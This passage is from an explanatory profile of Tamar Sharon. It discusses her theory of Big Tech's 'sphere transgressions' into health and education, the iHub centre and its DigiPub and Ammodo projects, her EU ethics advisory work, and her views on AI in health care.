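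Stevens and colleagues ask whether a digital sphere exists at all. Digital technology runs through medicine, schools and politics, so it may be more accurate to call it a layer across all the spheres. They say they can't fully settle this, but that the idea is useful because it helps people notice new risks. At a 2022 panel, Sharon similarly called spheres a somewhat heuristic concept and a transgression a "red flag" for further investigation, according to the UvA Institute for Advanced Study.

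This defence is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that the companies' power is illegitimate. If digital technology is now part of medicine, digital expertise is partly medical expertise, and those who have it may deserve some say in medicine. The authors also admit that Big Tech owes some of its success to dealing unlawfully with customers and buying up competitors. To that extent, the companies' advantage was already unfair before they took it into other fields.

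It is also unclear who should draw the borders. Walzer derives them from the meanings that members of a society share, and Sharon agrees with him that people must keep redrawing them. She has suggested setting conditions for entry through law, professional practice and oversight. But legislators and doctors may disagree about what medicine is for, and in her work on orders of worth she found people appealing to quite different values.

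Another objection is that stronger competition law might be enough, if scholars such as Shoshana Zuboff and José van Dijck are right to explain Big Tech's expansion through its control of data, markets and platforms. Stevens and colleagues reply that digitalization changes a sector even when nobody sells the data. Electronic patient records, for example, required doctors to collect and process different information. Stevens and colleagues add that hospitals and schools seek out the companies for their expertise as well as their market position.

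The reply works for patient records, but less well for contact tracing. The academics behind DP-3T had the expertise to design a very similar system, but they didn't control the world's two main mobile operating systems. That control is market power in a fairly ordinary sense, and a competition authority could in principle have ordered Apple and Google to open those systems to other designs. Market power explains better than Sharon's theory why a health ministry couldn't make the choice, though her theory is still needed to explain why the ministry should have made it.

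In the special issue, Ortolani writes about legal disputes and asks whether some transgressions do good. He describes a "counter-transgression" by law into the digital sphere. One example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which brings legal expertise and values into the company. Sharon had already allowed for this, writing in 2020 that complete separation between spheres may be neither desirable nor feasible, and asking in 2021 which transgressions might lead to "ethical innovation". This is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with a definition taken from Walzer, who considers transgressions unjust by nature.

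The theory therefore needs a way to distinguish acceptable from harmful cooperation. Digital Good was meant to provide conditions for partnerships between public institutions and technology companies, but its final report to the EU still says the team "will" develop them. Sharon's Vici project, DigiPub, continues the work.

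## What does she do now at iHub and as a public adviser?

In much of her current work, Sharon pursues a question from Digital Good about how hospitals, schools and governments can use digital technology without losing control of what they do.

### Running iHub

Sharon founded iHub in early 2019 with Bart Jacobs, a Radboud professor of computer security, privacy and identity. The university board, research funders and outside projects paid for it, according to Radboud University. Its current name, Interdisciplinary Hub for Digitalization and Society, fits Sharon's field better than the original, which referred to security, privacy and data governance and was close to Jacobs's field.

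The centre brings together philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists, linguists, historians and social scientists. It has four research lines: privacy and security, solidarity and justice, freedom and democracy, and expertise and meaningful work. Researchers also form groups around narrower themes, described in iHub's *Themes*. One group studies automated decisions, such as when insurers use software to set premiums or states use it to look for welfare fraud. Discrimination law prohibits some unfair results, such as treating an ethnic group worse. But software can also disadvantage people who share no legally protected characteristic, so the group needs philosophers as well as lawyers and programmers.

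iHub also has its own software lab, the iLab. In June 2026, iHub listed more than 70 people on its staff page, including about a dozen software developers. They build prototypes meant to show that technology can support public values.

One example is PubHubs, a social network that Jacobs started in November 2021 with José van Dijck, a media scholar at Utrecht University. They paid for it partly with prize money from two of the highest Dutch science awards. According to iHub's *PubHubs* (2024), the network consists of separate hubs for groups such as a school class, a sports club, a library or a neighbourhood. Users show only the part of their identity that matters in each hub, and may have to prove their identity where trust requires it. The software is open source, so anyone can inspect it.

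PubHubs has good values, but they have not made it easy to adopt. According to Civic Interaction Design's project page *What if social media were not commercially driven*, municipalities like the idea but want clearer examples of how it would work, and the designers still need to figure out how to combine privacy with ease of use.

Radboud has not published how the two directors divide their work, but their projects suggest that they divide it by expertise. Jacobs's projects, listed in iHub's *Bart Jacobs* (2024), are mostly about encryption, digital identity and online communication. Sharon studies how digital technology affects the values of public sectors. She also leads research teams whose grants support the whole centre, most clearly the Ammodo award.

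### The Ammodo award

In 2022, Sharon and her iHub colleagues won the Ammodo Science Award, a Dutch foundation's prize for groundbreaking research. They were one of two winners in the humanities, and the money was for extending their research.

The team's first plans came out of the pandemic. Sharon told Radboud University that they wanted to study whether COVID passes had made people used to digital surveillance, and what the legal and ethical consequences were. Ammodo's *Interdisciplinary Hub for Digitalization and Society* (2022) also lists tracking apps and wastewater monitoring. The team also planned studies of employees' experiences of working with AI and of discrimination by algorithms. They wanted to help prevent another case like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

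By 2025 the emphasis had changed. Radboud University's *Postdoc Position* advertised two research jobs in the Ammodo project, now titled "Securing public values in an age of digitalisation", with Sharon as principal investigator. Both jobs were for two years and had to start between October 2025 and January 2026. One researcher would analyse European digital policy, especially digital sovereignty and the shared "data spaces" that the EU is setting up. The other would use the idea of sphere transgressions to study AI and other digital technology in health. The advertisement does not mention pandemic surveillance.

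This change makes sense because COVID passes had gone out of use and European governments had become much more worried about their dependence on American technology. But it also makes the 2022 plans a poor guide to what the award has paid for. The two job descriptions are better evidence, and they lead directly to Sharon's newest project.

### DigiPub: why sovereignty and public values are not enough

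Sharon's Vici project, DigiPub, is about two things a public sector can lose when it digitalizes. The first is its autonomy, or control over its own affairs. A hospital that runs on Big Tech's services and infrastructure depends on the companies' decisions, and the public has less democratic oversight of it. The second is its integrity, or the survival of its particular values. Digitalization promises efficiency, convenience and personalization. These can conflict with empathy and continuity of care in health care, and with socialization and personal development in education, as iHub explains in its account of the project.

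Sharon considers European policymakers' two common responses too limited. One is to curb the power of Big Tech through regulation and greater digital sovereignty, which roughly means European control over the technology that Europe depends on. The other is to protect public values such as privacy when an institution digitalizes.

She objects to the first partly because, as she argued with Gellert, Big Tech's move into public sectors creates risks that EU regulation does not cover. She also thinks it is unclear what digital sovereignty should mean in a particular sector. A ministry might be satisfied if a European company stored its data, while a school might care more about whether teachers can decide what the software measures, which a European supplier would not guarantee.

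She objects that public values apply across all sectors, so they don't capture what is special about each one. Suppose a hospital replaces follow-up visits to a nurse with an app. The app could do well on both public values and digital sovereignty by protecting patients' privacy, being open to everyone and running on the hospital's own servers. But patients might still lose a nurse who knows them and notices when something is wrong.

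Lotje Siffels, who worked on Digital Good, makes a similar point about sovereignty in *Lecture*, Utrecht University's announcement of a talk on Big Tech in health care. Hospitals that replace the companies' tools with their own but keep the same digital values may still fail to protect the values of care.

A hospital can therefore have either autonomy or integrity without the other. It can own all its software and use it to make care colder, or buy a Google product that improves care but leaves the hospital dependent on the company. Sharon's framework is useful because it treats these as separate problems, which probably need separate remedies.

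Efficiency doesn't always come at the expense of empathy, however. An app that handles routine checks could give a nurse more time with the patients who need her most. Hospitals also turn to digital technology because they are short of staff, and a patient who waits months for an appointment gets no empathy either. So protecting integrity can't mean always putting a sector's older values first. The framework will have to help people decide how much of one value to give up for another.

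DigiPub has three aims. The empirical aim is to find out how digitalization affects autonomy and integrity in health, education and public administration. The conceptual aim is to develop a theory of justice for the digital age, based on the idea of separate spheres. Sharon plans to draw on several traditions in moral philosophy and on the project's findings in the three sectors. The normative aim is to write recommendations and assessment tools for practitioners, policymakers and technology developers.

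Public administration may be the hardest of the three sectors in which to find distinctive values. Most people could name something special to nursing or teaching, but the values of a good tax office, such as equal treatment and accountability, look much more like general public values. If the researchers can't find values particular to administration, the distinction between integrity and public values will be weaker there.

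DigiPub, which is still mostly a plan, also revises the approach of Sharon's own centre. Ammodo wrote in 2022 that iHub stood out from other research on digitalization by taking public values as its starting point. Sharon keeps those values but now thinks they leave out too much.

### Advising the European Commission

Sharon's most prominent advisory role is in the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE). Jacques Delors, then president of the European Commission, established the group in 1991. It is independent, and its members come from the natural and social sciences, the humanities and law. It advises the Commission on policies where science and technology raise ethical, social or fundamental rights questions, but the Commission is free to reject its advice.

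She joined the European Group on Ethics in January 2022 as one of 15 new members (EU Reporter, 2022). That mandate ended in 2025, and in February of that year the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, reappointed the group's chair, the political scientist Barbara Prainsack, for three more years, according to the University of Vienna's *Barbara Prainsack, Chair of the European Group on Ethics*. Sharon seems to have stayed on too, because her Radboud University staff profile, *prof. dr. T. Sharon (Tamar)*, still listed her as a member in August 2026. By then the group had shrunk to 11 members (EU Reporter, *European Group on Ethics publishes opinion on how a just green transition*, 2026).

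The EGE had already advised on AI and the future of work before Sharon joined, so that earlier advice should not be credited to her. At least three of its texts on digital technology or democracy date from her membership:

- "Democracy in the Digital Age" is an opinion that the group published on 21 June 2023. Von der Leyen had asked for it at a time of populist and autocratic shifts, according to University of Vienna's *Chair of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies*.
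- A statement on defending democracy in Europe followed in 2024, before elections across the continent. The Commission's vice-president Dubravka Šuica requested it as a follow-up to the opinion, as Academia Europaea's *Defending democracy in Europe* reports.
- "Governing Neuro-AI: Towards an Infrastructure Approach" is a statement of 8 September 2026 on AI that uses data from the brain and nervous system.

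The last of these deals most directly with AI. Researchers and companies can combine brain data from different sources and reuse it to train AI models, which could help with rehabilitation, for example. The group argues that regulators should consider the whole infrastructure for collecting and reusing brain data, not only single devices and privacy. Its recommendations, listed in ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026), include stronger protection under EU data law for brain data and for what others infer from it, and a review of whether existing EU rules fit the technology. The group also wants Europe to build its own capacity to govern these infrastructures in the public interest.

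This is close to Sharon's view that privacy is too narrow a test for Big Tech's role in health. But the statement is from the whole group, and the EGE has not said which members wrote which parts, so it would be a mistake to read it as her personal position.

Sharon had also addressed Dutch policymakers before she joined the EGE. In 2020 she gave the Els Borst Lecture, which the Centre for Ethics and Health has organized since 2013. The centre is run jointly by two bodies that advise the Dutch government on health. The published lecture, *Health disrupted* (Sharon, 2020), is about the loss of public values in the pursuit of better digital health.

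### What she has said about AI

Sharon usually discusses AI as part of digitalization, mostly in connection with health. Her fullest recent treatment is *The Increasing Influence of Big Tech in Health and Medicine* (Kraaijeveld and Sharon, 2025), written with her former team member Steven Kraaijeveld. They argue that medical ethics focuses too much on individual patients to deal with Big Tech's influence. They recommend public health ethics instead, because it covers effects on whole populations and when governments may intervene.

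Their best example is "paying twice". A technology company may need medical records to train an AI system that helps doctors make decisions. The public has already paid to create those records, but the company owns the finished system and can sell it back to the hospitals. Individual patients may have nothing to complain about, since each might get a better diagnosis, but the public loses money it could have spent on other care.

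Kraaijeveld and Sharon say something like this nearly happened in Britain. During the pandemic, the National Health Service gave Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir access to data in return for analysis, and the original terms gave the companies property rights in the AI models they trained. Kraaijeveld and Sharon see a similar risk in the European Health Data Space, which opens health data to technology companies for developing medical AI without specifying how European health services will share in the value. They suggest that governments charge for access, negotiate lower prices or set other conditions.

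They accept that some of these products might never exist without the companies, but they don't think this makes paying twice fair. That seems right, although the size of the charge then matters. If a government asks for too much, a useful tool may not get built, and that would hurt patients too.

The paper is less specific about when governments should step in. It relies on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows the state to restrict freedom to prevent harm to others. It says that "unacceptable risks" to public health give a reason to intervene, but not how large a risk has to be. The principle also fits some of the paper's examples better than others, since a bad deal over data wastes public money but does not directly harm anyone's health.

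Kraaijeveld and Sharon also discuss AI assistants for patients, such as a medical language model from Google that can hold a conversation and seem empathetic. They worry that such tools will widen health inequalities, because people with weak reading or digital skills may be unable to use them. They add that a company's medical products are usually part of a larger package of devices, apps and cloud services, which makes it hard for a hospital to switch to another provider. In another 2025 article, *Technosolutionism and the empathetic medical chatbot*, Sharon connects chatbots with her earlier criticism of technosolutionism.

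She presents the same concerns to a wider public. *The Digital Dilemma*, a documentary by Stephane Kaas about her research, premiered on 13 March 2025 and is available online. It covers how Big Tech's role in health care and education affects privacy, autonomy and public accountability, according to iHub's *The Digital Dilemma* (2025). The film is part of a series from Ammodo, the foundation that also funds her research, so it is more a presentation of her ideas than an independent test of them.

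Radboud Reflects, the university's public events programme, announced an interview with her at a festival in Nijmegen on 7 March 2026. Its text *The Digital Age* presents her argument that digitization has become "our new framework for thinking". On this view, people now expect digitization to solve problems in education, health care and even the courts, which may leave less room for creativity, empathy or the right to a fair trial. This claim is broader than her work on Big Tech, because a society could think this way even if no large company were involved.

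A search of Sharon's papers, interviews and talks found no statement on catastrophic risks from AI or on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.
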